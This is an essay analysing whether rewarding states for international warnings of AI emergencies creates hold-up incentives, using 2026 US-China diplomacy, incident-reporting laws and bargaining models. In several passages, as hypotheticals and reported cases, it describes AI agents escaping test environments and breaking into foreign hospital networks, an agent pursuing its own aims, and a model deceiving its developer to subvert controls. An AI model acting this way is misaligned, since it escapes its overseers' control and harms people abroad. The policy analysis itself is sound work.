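# Hold-up Incentives When International Warnings of AI Emergencies Are Tied to Rewards

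## Warnings of AI emergencies and the rewards that could be attached to them

An AI emergency is an event, caused by an AI system, that can harm people in several countries and leaves little time to respond. For example, software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) might leave the computers on which a company was testing them and break into networks abroad, or someone might steal a model and use it to help build a biological weapon. The government of the country where the emergency begins, called the reporting state, will often learn of it before other governments do. The governments that it could warn, and that could use the warning to limit the harm, are called the receiving states.

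A state has reasons not to report an AI emergency, since a warning can embarrass it and the company responsible, expose secrets and invite retaliation. Receiving states could make up for this by offering rewards such as money, computing power, access to advanced models or technical help. But the prospect of a reward also gives the reporting state something to bargain over when other countries most need its information. It might wait for a better offer, add unrelated demands, or report the emergency but withhold the files. Economists call this hold-up, in which one side exploits the bargaining power it gains once the other depends on it. No known scheme rewards states for warnings about AI, so evidence of how they would behave comes mostly from other fields, such as disease reporting and the trade in software vulnerabilities, and from the AI incidents of 2026.

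### What a warning consists of

A warning has up to three parts, and a state can give one without the others. The alert is a message that something dangerous has happened, with its kind, time and likely reach. Technical detail is the information others need to understand the event and stop it: incident logs, transcripts of what the agents did, and model artifacts, which are files from the AI system, such as its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the tools it was running with. Continued cooperation means that, over the following days and weeks, the reporting state answers questions, corrects its first account and confirms that every copy of the system is off.

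Suppose a laboratory discovers that AI agents from one of its tests have been inside hospital networks in two neighboring countries for several days. A phone call is enough to warn the hospitals, which can then disconnect machines. But their engineers need the laboratory's logs to learn which passwords the agents took and what they left behind, and nobody abroad can tell whether the event is over unless the laboratory cooperates over the following days.

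The parts of a warning also harm the reporting state in different ways. An alert does some damage to its reputation but reveals few secrets, while technical detail may show a rival how a leading model works. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judged in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that China cannot accept verification rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They were writing about treaties in ordinary times, but handing over a model artifact in an emergency would involve the same kind of access.

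An alert between rivals also has to convey that the event is an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure.

### From company to government to other governments

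A government can only pass on what it knows, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Their remedies include trusted ways for laboratories to share that data with governments, national crisis powers that start when pre-defined conditions occur, and diplomatic back-channels modelled on the Cold War "red phones".

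A warning travels in at least two steps, from the company to its own government and then to other governments. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would both first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and he expected that they would also need technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

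The path can fail at its first step, when a laboratory must decide whether to report a problem. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The article also describes a case from October 2026 in which a team of investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents, linked to the Chinese company Tencent, that was seeking information from a map application. Tencent answered that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of third-party models, and that its review had found no deliberate targeting. The event was minor, but it was the investigators who reported it, not Tencent. The case also suggests that paying a state for warnings gives the company that holds the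 logs no reason to report, unless the state shares the payment or compels the company to report.

Once the news reaches a government, an official has to judge whether it is serious enough to tell a foreign power, and know whom to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and services with a stake in the matter, including the army, and finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. It describes the American evaluation process, begun under an executive order of June 2026, as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The channel for less serious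 incidents is still undecided.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have agreed to set up a channel for warnings of AI emergencies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to it at their Washington summit four days later. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for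 "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also founded a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two steps but kept the word AI. Neither government's wording attaches a reward to a warning.

It does not define an incident either. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The American description has also changed, since the proposal of 20 September concerned incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026) and the fact sheet does not include that limit.

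Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. In EconoTimes' account of the speech, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), either government could quickly tell the other of a serious incident involving its own models. By that account, the warning always comes from the country that built the model. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet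 resources in either country, and the victim might well notice that first.

Officials were to work out the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent named one specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters the same day that there would be "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what these would look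 like or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The promised November exchange therefore took place if the leaders' own meeting counts, which is how The Korea Times had read the phrase in the fact sheet. But in the reports by The Straits Times and KJZZ of Bessent's interview and Trump's briefing, neither man mentioned a meeting of the Dialogue or terms for the channel. The two governments have committed to warn each other, but they have published no list of triggers, named no contacts, and stated no duty for companies to supply the information.

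### What the law already makes companies report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most capable models, requires them to report "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most reporting triggers in the two laws require harm to have occurred. All four categories of serious incident in the EU Act require this, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. The only SB 53 trigger that does not require confirmed harm is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.

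On this reading, a company that loses control of its model weights does not have to report it to California until someone is hurt or something is damaged. The company may never learn of the harm, because it occurs outside the company's own systems. Gomez and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They would allow reporting before harm when three conditions are all met: the time for intervening is short, severe and irreversible harm is probable without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. An AI emergency would usually meet all three.

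The same authors wrote their own rules for deciding when an incident deserves international attention, and tested them on ten cases. They apply eight criteria in sequence, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion such as military use applies. Assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer lead to immediate escalation. Later criteria cover how to group related small incidents, how severe the harm is, whether containment needs other countries, whether damage in one country will permanently affect others, and whether a near miss has revealed a wider weakness. For each case, the authors asked whether the rules would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

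Of the ten cases, the rules graded five as needing international coordination, among them a state-sponsored cyber-espionage operation that used AI. They graded two as worth sharing information or offering help, and discarded three. The loss-of-control case, an autonomous agent that pursued its own aims, reached only the middle grade. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible sign of danger, which is close to what an international warning system is meant to prevent. Ten cases picked by the people who wrote the criteria cannot give a failure rate, but they show where such rules fail. Gomez and colleagues trace most of the problems to a stage before the trigger, because a threshold is useless if nobody has defined the harm or holds the data that would show it.

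### Benefits that could serve as rewards

AI policy writers have described in some detail what countries could share, though for purposes other than rewarding warnings. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of sharing. A country can share the resources for building AI, including computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, programming interfaces or openly released models. Or it can share money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue, perhaps through a global fund. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and training,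 and adds a third pillar, preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

That third pillar limits what can serve as a reward. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing may put dangerous systems into more hands, and it would be hard to justify giving a stronger model to a state that has just lost control of one. They add that benefits may spread through the market anyway. A government that can already buy a subscription to a model gains little from being promised access to it. Money avoids both problems. Computing power falls between money and model access, because its danger depends on what the recipient trains with it.

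Both groups would make the benefits conditional on conduct over time. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could encourage participation in international cooperation by making access depend on compliance with safety protocols. Adan and colleagues speak of sharing "under conditions of safety". Neither ties a benefit to a particular warning. The protocols could still reward warnings indirectly if they included a duty to report incidents, because a state that hid an emergency would risk losing its benefits. By contrast, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between the two governments' technical experts and opposes turning the exchange into a negotiation in which one side gives something up in return.

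The countries that these proposals would help also differ from those most likely to have an emergency to report. Benefit sharing mainly concerns poorer states that lack advanced AI. An emergency is more likely to begin where the most capable models are, and in January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as hosts for developing such models. The United States does not need computing power from other countries. A reward would carry more weight with a state that hosts a foreign company's data center, a state where somebody has modified an openly released model, or China, which wants chips that Washington restricts.

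### Three ways of giving the same thing

A state that warns of an AI emergency can receive the same reward, such as a thousand hours on a supercomputer, under different rules. The rules differ in when the parties agree on the amount and what event triggers its release.

A state receives a membership benefit for joining an agreement and keeping its rules, whether or not an emergency ever occurs. For example, every member that makes its AI companies report incidents might receive a yearly allotment of computing time. The proposals from the Centre for the Governance of AI and from Oxford are of this type. The parties also agree on the size of a pre-set reward beforehand, but it is due only when a state gives a warning. A fund might, for example, promise 50 million dollars for any alert that proves genuine. Both types are committed benefits, because their size and conditions are set before there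 is any danger to bargain over.

The amount of a negotiated payment is set only after the danger is known. For example, a government might call to warn that AI agents have escaped from a laboratory on its territory, then spend the next few days negotiating with the receiving states over what it will get for the logs. A treaty can lead to such negotiations even if no one intended it to. If it promises "appropriate compensation" for a warning, the reward looks pre-set when the treaty is signed, but because the signatories have named no sum, they will have to agree on one during the emergency.

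## What hold-up means and whether a warning fits the definition

Economists developed the idea of hold-up for companies that build equipment for a single customer, and a warning may not meet its conditions, even when a state bargains over its logs while agents spread through foreign networks. Che and Sákovics write in *The Hold-up Problem* that it arises when someone makes a relationship-specific investment, meaning one that is worth more with one trading partner than with any other, and that partner can then take part of the return. Hold-up also requires a contract with gaps, and bargaining after the investor has spent the money and cannot get it back.

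### A printing press that is expensive to move

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard example of hold-up. The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so he breaks even. If the deal ended, a second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

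Once the press is in place, the first publisher can plead that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner is better off accepting than switching to the second publisher, although at that price he will never recover what he paid for the press. He stands to lose almost $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher he could lose up to $3,000 a day, the amount by which the press's earnings after running costs exceed its value elsewhere. Klein and colleagues call this excess a quasi-rent. It does not depend on a monopoly. The owner might have had dozens of publishers to choose from when he signed, and he lost that choice only by installing the press.

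The owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper has to appear every day, so he can claim a breakdown or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. A contract that clearly forbids this gives limited protection, because the newspaper cannot wait for a court. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country. Information about an AI emergency is urgent in the way a newspaper is, because it loses much of its value within days.

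Hold-up also wastes resources, since people spend money to protect themselves from it. The publisher might pay for standby presses it would otherwise not need, and press owners might avoid equipment that suits only one customer. Klein and colleagues mostly wrote of "opportunistic behavior" and credited the phrase "hold up" to the economist Victor Goldberg, but Klein later used that phrase for the same problem in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988).

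Klein later treated hold-up as a risk that companies knowingly accept. *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) quotes the abstract of an article in which he argues that written terms and private enforcement together keep a relationship stable only within a certain range. Hold-up happens when an unexpected event pushes the relationship outside that range. Two governments might warn each other of minor incidents for years because each wants the practice to continue. But they may not keep doing so in an emergency, when one of them could gain more from a single bargain than from all the future warnings it would lose.

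### Contracts that cannot cover every case

If the parties could settle every price and duty before anyone invested, they would have nothing left to bargain over. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why parties often cannot do this, using the example of a power station built next to a coal mine. The station's boiler works badly on impure coal, and coal can be impure in so many ways that the contract may not be able to cover them all. Once everyone can see that the problem is, for instance, high ash content, a clause about ash is easy to write, but by then the boiler has already been installed.

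Until the two companies agree on that clause, the mine's owner decides which part to dig. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The same problem arises with the logs of an AI emergency. A treaty can require "relevant technical information", but nobody can list in advance the files that engineers will need. When agents break into a hospital, the engineers soon know that they need, for example, a record of every password the agents copied. Whoever controls the computer that stores this record can then decide whether to release it.

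In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers first invest and later decide how to produce, and no contract can fix either choice beforehand. At the production stage, both have the same information and can bargain at no cost, so they always reach the best decision and split the gain equally. But their investments are already distorted, because each manager invested partly to do well if bargaining failed. That possibility gets half the weight in the investment choice, even though bargaining never fails.

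Moore and Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) identifies another source of gaps in contracts. The parties may be unable to describe possible events precisely enough for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which of them occurred. Two governments might both know that an escape was serious and still be unable to prove it to an arbitrator. If a reward depends on how serious the escape was, they will end up negotiating over the reward.

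### How Nash divides a gain

Economists usually start from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, to predict the price that such a negotiation produces. Nash asked how two rational people would divide the benefit of cooperating if they were equally skilled at bargaining and each knew what the other wanted. His answer depends on what happens if they do not cooperate, which economists now call the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines it as what each player receives without an agreement.

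Nash required the solution to meet a few conditions. It should leave no alternative that both sides would prefer. If the parties would choose a certain bargain from a long list, they should also choose it from a shorter version of that list that still contains it. And if their positions are the same in every respect, they should do equally well. He proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the bargain that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. When the two sides can pay each other, and each values an extra dollar about the same, both make the same profit.

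### A warning that loses value every day

Suppose a warning given on day *t* of an emergency saves the receiving states 100 − 10*t* units of money. Giving it costs the reporting state 20, through embarrassment and lost secrets. Without an agreement, the reporting state gives no warning and neither side gains anything.

On day 0, the Nash price is 60, because that price maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. At 60 each side gains 40, and the product is 1,600. At 50 the reporting state gains 30 and the receiving states gain 50, so the product is 1,500. A price of 70 reverses these gains and gives the same product. The Nash price equals the cost of 20 plus half of the total gain of 80.

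Each day of delay destroys 10 and lowers the price by 5, so the two sides share the loss.

| Day of agreement | Value to receiving states | Price | Net gain of each side | Total lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

If the talks last until day 3, the price is 45 and each side gains 25. Together they gain 30 less than if they had agreed on day 0. From day 8 on, the warning saves no more than it costs.

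The reporting state also has to detect the emergency before it can warn anyone. Suppose detection costs 50, for staff who trace what its companies' agents do abroad. Detection is worthwhile overall because it makes possible a gain of 80. But the reporting state expects to receive only 40 of that gain, so it would lose 10 by paying for detection and does not pay for it. The receiving states then lose their 40 as well. If both sides could rely in advance on a price from 70 to 100, neither would be worse off than without detection.

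The same problem can reduce detection without eliminating it. Suppose that catching an emergency is worth 80, and that spending 10 on monitoring gives a 40 percent chance of catching it, spending 20 gives 60 percent, and spending 30 gives 70 percent. The second 10 adds 16 to the expected benefit, so it is worth spending. The third adds only 8, so it is not. But the reporting state receives half of the benefit, so the second 10 brings it 8. It therefore spends 10 and has a 40 percent chance of catching the emergency, instead of the 60 percent that would be best overall.

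### Whether the equal split is realistic

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys models of the negotiation itself, which Nash did not describe. In these models, two sides take turns making offers and each can refuse. The method also works for the warning. Suppose that the sides take turns, with one offer a day. On day 7 only 10 remains to be gained, and whoever makes the offer can keep all of it, because nothing will be left on day 8. The side making the offer on day 6 must therefore offer the other side 10 of the remaining 20, and keeps 10. Repeating this step back to day 0 gives each side 40, as Nash's rule does.

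The result changes if one side is in more of a hurry. In the models that Binmore and his co-authors survey, a more patient player gets at least as much as a less patient one would in the same position, and usually more. A reporting state whose own hospitals are under attack would probably settle for less than 60, and a state that the agents had left alone might get more. The models also predict that the two sides agree on the first offer, so a three-day delay must come from something the models leave out, such as uncertainty about what the other side would accept.

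Receiving states may also be able to protect themselves by cutting off the affected networks, a crude measure that would make the warning useless. Suppose this would save them 30. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) uses an analysis of strategy to predict that an alternative affects the deal only if a bargainer would really choose it. Receiving states that already expect 40 from the bargain would not walk away for 30, so the price stays at 60. The conventional prediction is that they would get 30 plus half of whatever the warning adds, which would reduce the price to 45, but the experiment supported the strategic prediction over this one. If cutting off the networks saved them 55, the reporting state would have to lower its price to 45 to keep them from choosing that option.

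The choice of disagreement point therefore needs care, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) also stress in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They compared bargainers who hurry because they value time with bargainers who fear the talks will break down. In both cases the result approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller picks the disagreement point that suits the situation.

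### Four kinds of behaviour that resemble hold-up

A state that hides an emergency for fear of punishment may look just like one that is waiting for a better price, since both are silent. A promise not to impose sanctions would persuade the first to speak but would have little effect on the second. In the example, suppose the reporting state expects sanctions worth 70 on top of the usual cost. Giving the warning would then cost it 90, and from day 1 no price could make both sides better off. A state that calls on day 2 and demands written immunity before it will send the logs is harder to classify. Immunity for the incident itself only removes a cost of warning, so a state might ask for it without seeking any profit. If the state also wants immunity for an older, unrelated offence, it is using the emergency to gain something extra.

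Extortion involves a threat to make matters worse, whereas a state engaged in hold-up refuses to make them better. Nash's 1950 theory covers only situations in which neither side can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended it to situations in which threats matter. Suppose the reporting state could credibly threaten, at no cost to itself, to do another 40 of damage. Without an agreement the receiving states would now be at −40, so an agreement is worth 120 to the two sides together. Splitting that equally raises the price from 60 to 80, although the warning is no more useful than before. It is harder to classify a state that could shut down the servers from which the agents are attacking but wants to be paid for doing so. It has not threatened any new harm. But if states have a duty to stop attacks from their own territory, doing nothing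 is already a breach, and the demand is closer to extortion.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. It affects what a state does before an emergency, while hold-up happens once others depend on that state. At a price of 60, an emergency that does no damage at home leaves the reporting state 40 better off than a quiet year, so it has less reason to prevent one. Fixing the price in advance does not solve this. Moral hazard and hold-up are hard to tell apart when a government disbands the team that monitors its companies' agents. The government may be careless, or it may have calculated that the team costs 50 and brings in 40. A guaranteed payment of 75 would help to show which, because it would make the team worth keeping for a government that had feared a poor return. It would also give a careless government even less reason to prevent emergencies.

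Ordinary haggling also involves delay and tough demands. Klein and colleagues distinguish the costs of reaching an agreement from the costs of making sure people comply with it, and they place hold-up in the second group. One test is whether either side gave up alternatives because it was relying on the other. A state that hosts a foreign data center might call a neighbour it has never dealt with and ask for 60. The neighbour is desperate, but it has not invested anything in the relationship, so under the 1978 definition the caller is closer to a monopolist. The delay does just as much harm, which is a good reason to use the term hold-up more loosely for any case in which one side exploits the other's dependence. The distinction still matters for remedies, since only states that are in contact before the emergency can agree on a price in advance.

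### Who has sunk an investment

On the strict definition, the clearest investor in the example is the reporting state. It spends 50 on detection, and the receiving states then take half of the return. So the state that seems to have all the power during the emergency is also the victim of hold-up, and it responds by not looking for emergencies.

The hold-up problem is worse when the investment is more specific. Much of the monitoring that would reveal an AI emergency also protects the country that pays for it. If detection saved the reporting state more than 10 at home, that saving plus the 40 it expects from the warning would make the investment worthwhile. The problem is greatest for work that mainly helps other countries, such as keeping detailed records of what agents did on computers abroad or searching for copies of a model that have left the country.

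Receiving states can also sink an investment, by deciding not to build something. Suppose one emergency is certain to come, and for 45 they could set up their own monitoring that would give them the same information on day 0. Before the emergency, they would never promise more than 45 for a warning. If they trust the other government and build nothing, they will have no alternative when the emergency arrives, and the price will be 60. The reporting state gets the extra 15 only because the others relied on it, so this is hold-up in the strict sense. Fearing this, receiving states might build the monitoring anyway, as the publisher might keep a standby press, and spend 45 on information that the other government could have supplied for 20.

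The underinvestment result also has exceptions. *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (Che and Sákovics, 2001) concludes that hold-up need not lead to too little investment if the parties can keep investing while they bargain and are patient enough. These conditions might hold for two governments that build up their monitoring over many years, but they do not hold during an emergency, when neither side can wait.

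### Whether the contract and the bargaining fit

Warnings fit the condition of an incomplete contract well, though some parts of a warning fit better than others. States can define an alert fairly closely in an agreement, but they can specify much less about which files or answers will be useful. Verification is also difficult, because an arbitrator could check from a time stamp when a message arrived but could hardly check whether the reporting state had sent everything it knew.

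The assumption that both sides know the same things fits warnings badly. In the worked example, both know that the warning is worth 100 on day 0. But a reporting state may know that AI agents are inside a hospital network while the hospital knows nothing, and describing the danger gives away part of the information the state is selling. The price of 60 is therefore best treated as a benchmark for an emergency whose seriousness is obvious to everyone.

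Grossman and Hart's model also leaves out the losses that matter most in an emergency, those that occur during bargaining, because it assumes that managers bargain at no cost. Grossman and Hart note that a more complex model, with renegotiation costs, would include such losses. The 30 lost by day 3 is a loss of this type, and people may die because of it. The newspaper example from Klein and colleagues is closer to the case of a warning, since the threat in it works because delay is expensive.

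### Information that can be copied

Unlike a printing press, which can serve only one publisher at a time, a warning can help every threatened state at once. This weakens the reporting state's bargaining position, because a state that has bought a warning can pass it on to others for free. Suppose the 100 saved on day 0 is spread evenly over five receiving states. Each would pay at most 20 alone, which just covers the reporting state's cost, and each would prefer that another state pay.

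*Relationship-Specific Investment and Multiple Interested Parties* (Oexl, 2018) studies a seller who deals with several parties that all want the seller to make the same improvement. Its solution relies on the parties being able to see one another's purchases, but governments that receive secret warnings might not know who else had paid. They could negotiate as a group, but they would first have to agree on an offer, which could take days.

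Although a warning can be copied, it is still specific to a small group of buyers and a short period. The press owner could turn to a second publisher, but a reporting state with a list of passwords stolen from one country's hospitals has little to offer countries that the agents never reached. Even to the hospitals, the list soon loses its value, because they change the passwords.

The parts of a warning differ in how well they fit the definition. Anyone can forward an alert. Logs and model artifacts are also easy to copy, but the holder can release them a few at a time and bargain over each release. Continued cooperation is closest to the printing press, because receiving states may need it every day for weeks and cannot get the same service elsewhere.

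### Whether the main powers would buy or sell

The United States and China, where emergencies are most likely to begin, would both sell and buy warnings, since each has hospitals, banks and power grids that agents from the other country could attack. Suppose one emergency begins in each country. If both governments charge 60 for a warning on day 0, each gains 40 as the seller and 40 as the buyer, or 80 in total. If both warn for free, each loses 20 by giving a warning and saves 100 by receiving one, which is also 80. Between equals, the payments cancel out, so charging only adds a risk of delay. If each sale takes until day 3, each country gains only 50.

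This gives the two governments a reason to want a channel without rewards, like the one they agreed to in September 2026, but it does not stop either from asking for money when it has a warning to give. Klein and colleagues describe a way to enforce promises without a court, in which a party that behaves badly loses future business. Here it would lose future warnings. This works as long as both governments expect to need those warnings and neither could gain too much from a single emergency.

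The balance changes if emergencies begin more often in one country. Suppose three out of four start in the United States. With free warnings, the United States would gain 40 over the four emergencies and China 280. At a price of 60 per warning, each would gain 160. Paid warnings would benefit the country that causes most of the emergencies. Payment may be necessary to get that country to warn others, but the countries receiving the warnings would find it hard to accept.

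Smaller states will usually be buyers of warnings, but some might have a single warning to sell, for example because they host a foreign company's data center. If such a state does not expect to need future warnings, it has little to fear from losing them, and its demands would be harder to restrain than a major power's.

### How receiving states can exploit the one that warns

Before it pays for detection, the reporting state needs a price of at least 70 to cover the 50 for detection and the 20 for giving the warning. Once it has paid for detection, it is better off accepting anything above 20 than keeping quiet. Receiving states that can wait, or that have a good alternative, can therefore offer it 25. The press owner likewise accepts a price below what he needed because the press is already in place.

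The reporting state may also need help. If agents have damaged its networks, it may want foreign engineers, or the cooperation of a foreign company whose cloud servers the agents are using. The receiving states can then delay that help until they get better terms, such as permission to inspect the model's internals. Once the reporting state has sent an alert, it cannot take the information back, so the others could refuse to make a payment they had promised.

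Klein and colleagues point out that the same fear discourages private investment in countries whose governments are unpredictable. A government can change the rules that are supposed to bind it, and in a deal over a warning both partners are governments. A reporting state that expects the other to change the rules has reason to spend less on detection and to keep some of the logs as security until the payment arrives. To other countries, keeping logs as security would look the same as holding them back to raise the price.

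## When a reward makes a state delay its warning

In the worked example, a warning loses a tenth of its original value every day, so both sides do worse the later they agree. A reward might still lead the reporting state to wait. The argument for this has four premises. First, the state learns of the emergency before anyone abroad does, so it can choose when to give the warning. Second, nobody has fixed the reward in advance, or its size depends on when the state gives the warning. Third, the state expects a larger reward if it waits. Fourth, the extra reward outweighs the drawbacks of waiting, which include damage at home and the risk that other countries find out for themselves.

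Even if all four conditions hold, a reward delays a warning only if the state would have warned sooner without one. Warning costs the reporting state 20, so a government that considered only its own costs would never warn without a reward. If a price of 45 brings a warning on day 3, the receiving states save 70 and pay 45, which leaves them 25 better off than if no warning came. The reward does harm when the state would have warned on day 0 without it, because a treaty obliged it to or because it expected warnings in return.

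### Why fully informed bargainers would not wait

Fully informed bargainers who take turns making offers should agree on the first offer, which is the main reason to doubt that the state would gain by waiting. Rubinstein proved this in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) for talks that have no deadline and in which each round of waiting shrinks the sum to be divided.

Suppose the gain of 80 from a warning shrinks by 10 percent with each day of talks. The side that makes the first offer keeps about 42 and offers the other about 38. The other side could refuse and make its own offer the next day, but the gain would have shrunk to 72, and its share for making the offer would again be about 38. It gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts. Hold-up in this model moves money from one government to another without delaying the warning, so the hospitals still get the list of stolen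 passwords on day 0.

The same reasoning applies to the decision to call. A reporting state that expects to split the gain equally would call at once, because it would get 60 by calling on day 0 and 45 by calling on day 3. This holds only if both sides know what the warning is worth, what the reporting state gives up by sharing it and how fast it loses value, and if neither expects the terms to improve for some outside reason. A government that has just discovered escaped agents knows few of these things, and the governments it might call know even fewer.

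### Waiting to show what a warning is worth

Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, studied a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the goods. Whoever receives an offer can take as long as they like to answer. A buyer loses more by waiting if he values the goods highly. A buyer who values them little can therefore wait longer than a high-value buyer would, which proves to the seller that he won't pay a high price.

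Suppose the reporting state does not know whether the receiving state's hospitals have good backups. The warning is worth 100 on day 0 if the backups are poor and 60 if they are good, and in both cases it loses a tenth of its day-0 value each day. If the reporting state knew how good the backups were, the equal split would give a price of 60 for poor backups and 40 for good ones. But any government would claim to have good backups if the claim alone lowered the price.

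Waiting makes a state's claim to have good backups believable. A state with poor backups gains 40 by paying 60 at once. If it pretended to have good backups and waited three days, it would pay 31 for a warning then worth 70 and gain only 39, so it pays at once. A state with good backups gains nothing by paying 60 on day 0, so it waits three days, pays 31 for a warning then worth 42, and gains 11. If the reporting state had believed it on day 0, the two sides would have shared a gain of 40.

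The reporting state can use silence in the same way. If its own clinics were under attack, it would lose by holding out, so several days of silence suggest that it is safe and can wait for a larger reward. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the argument to talks in which neither side knows how much a deal is worth to the other, so both have a reason to wait.

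Economists disagree about how long such delays should last. Gul and Sonnenschein (1988), in *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, concluded that under certain conditions the delay shrinks to almost nothing as the time between offers gets shorter, because a seller who can quickly lower the price will do so. Two governments on a telephone line can make offers every few minutes. Admati and Perry avoid this result because in their model neither side can hurry the other's answer.

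Before the first alert, the receiving states also cannot infer anything from the reporting state's silence, because they do not yet know that there is anything to negotiate. This mechanism therefore explains a slow settlement after a vague first message, or after rumours have spread, much better than it explains a late first alert.

### Rewards that grow with the damage

A state has a simpler reason to delay the first alert if the reward grows while it waits. Donors often give more after a visible disaster than after a warning, and a fund might adopt a rule with the same effect. Suppose a fund pays 30 for a warning and adds 10 for each day of confirmed damage. After its cost of 20, the state gains 10 if it warns on day 0 and 40 if it warns on day 3. The receiving states lose 30 over those three days.

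A state has less reason to delay if another country might find the agents first. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of this each day, and that the reporting state gets nothing if it happens.

| Day of warning | Gain if nobody else has found out | Chance that nobody else has | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 49% | 14.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 34% | 13.7 |

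The state does best by waiting until day 2. If the daily chance of discovery were above 50 percent, the state would call at once, and if the chance were very small, it would wait until the fund stopped adding money. Damage at home also gives the state a reason to call sooner. The state most likely to wait is therefore one whose agents are doing harm only abroad, on networks whose owners have not noticed.

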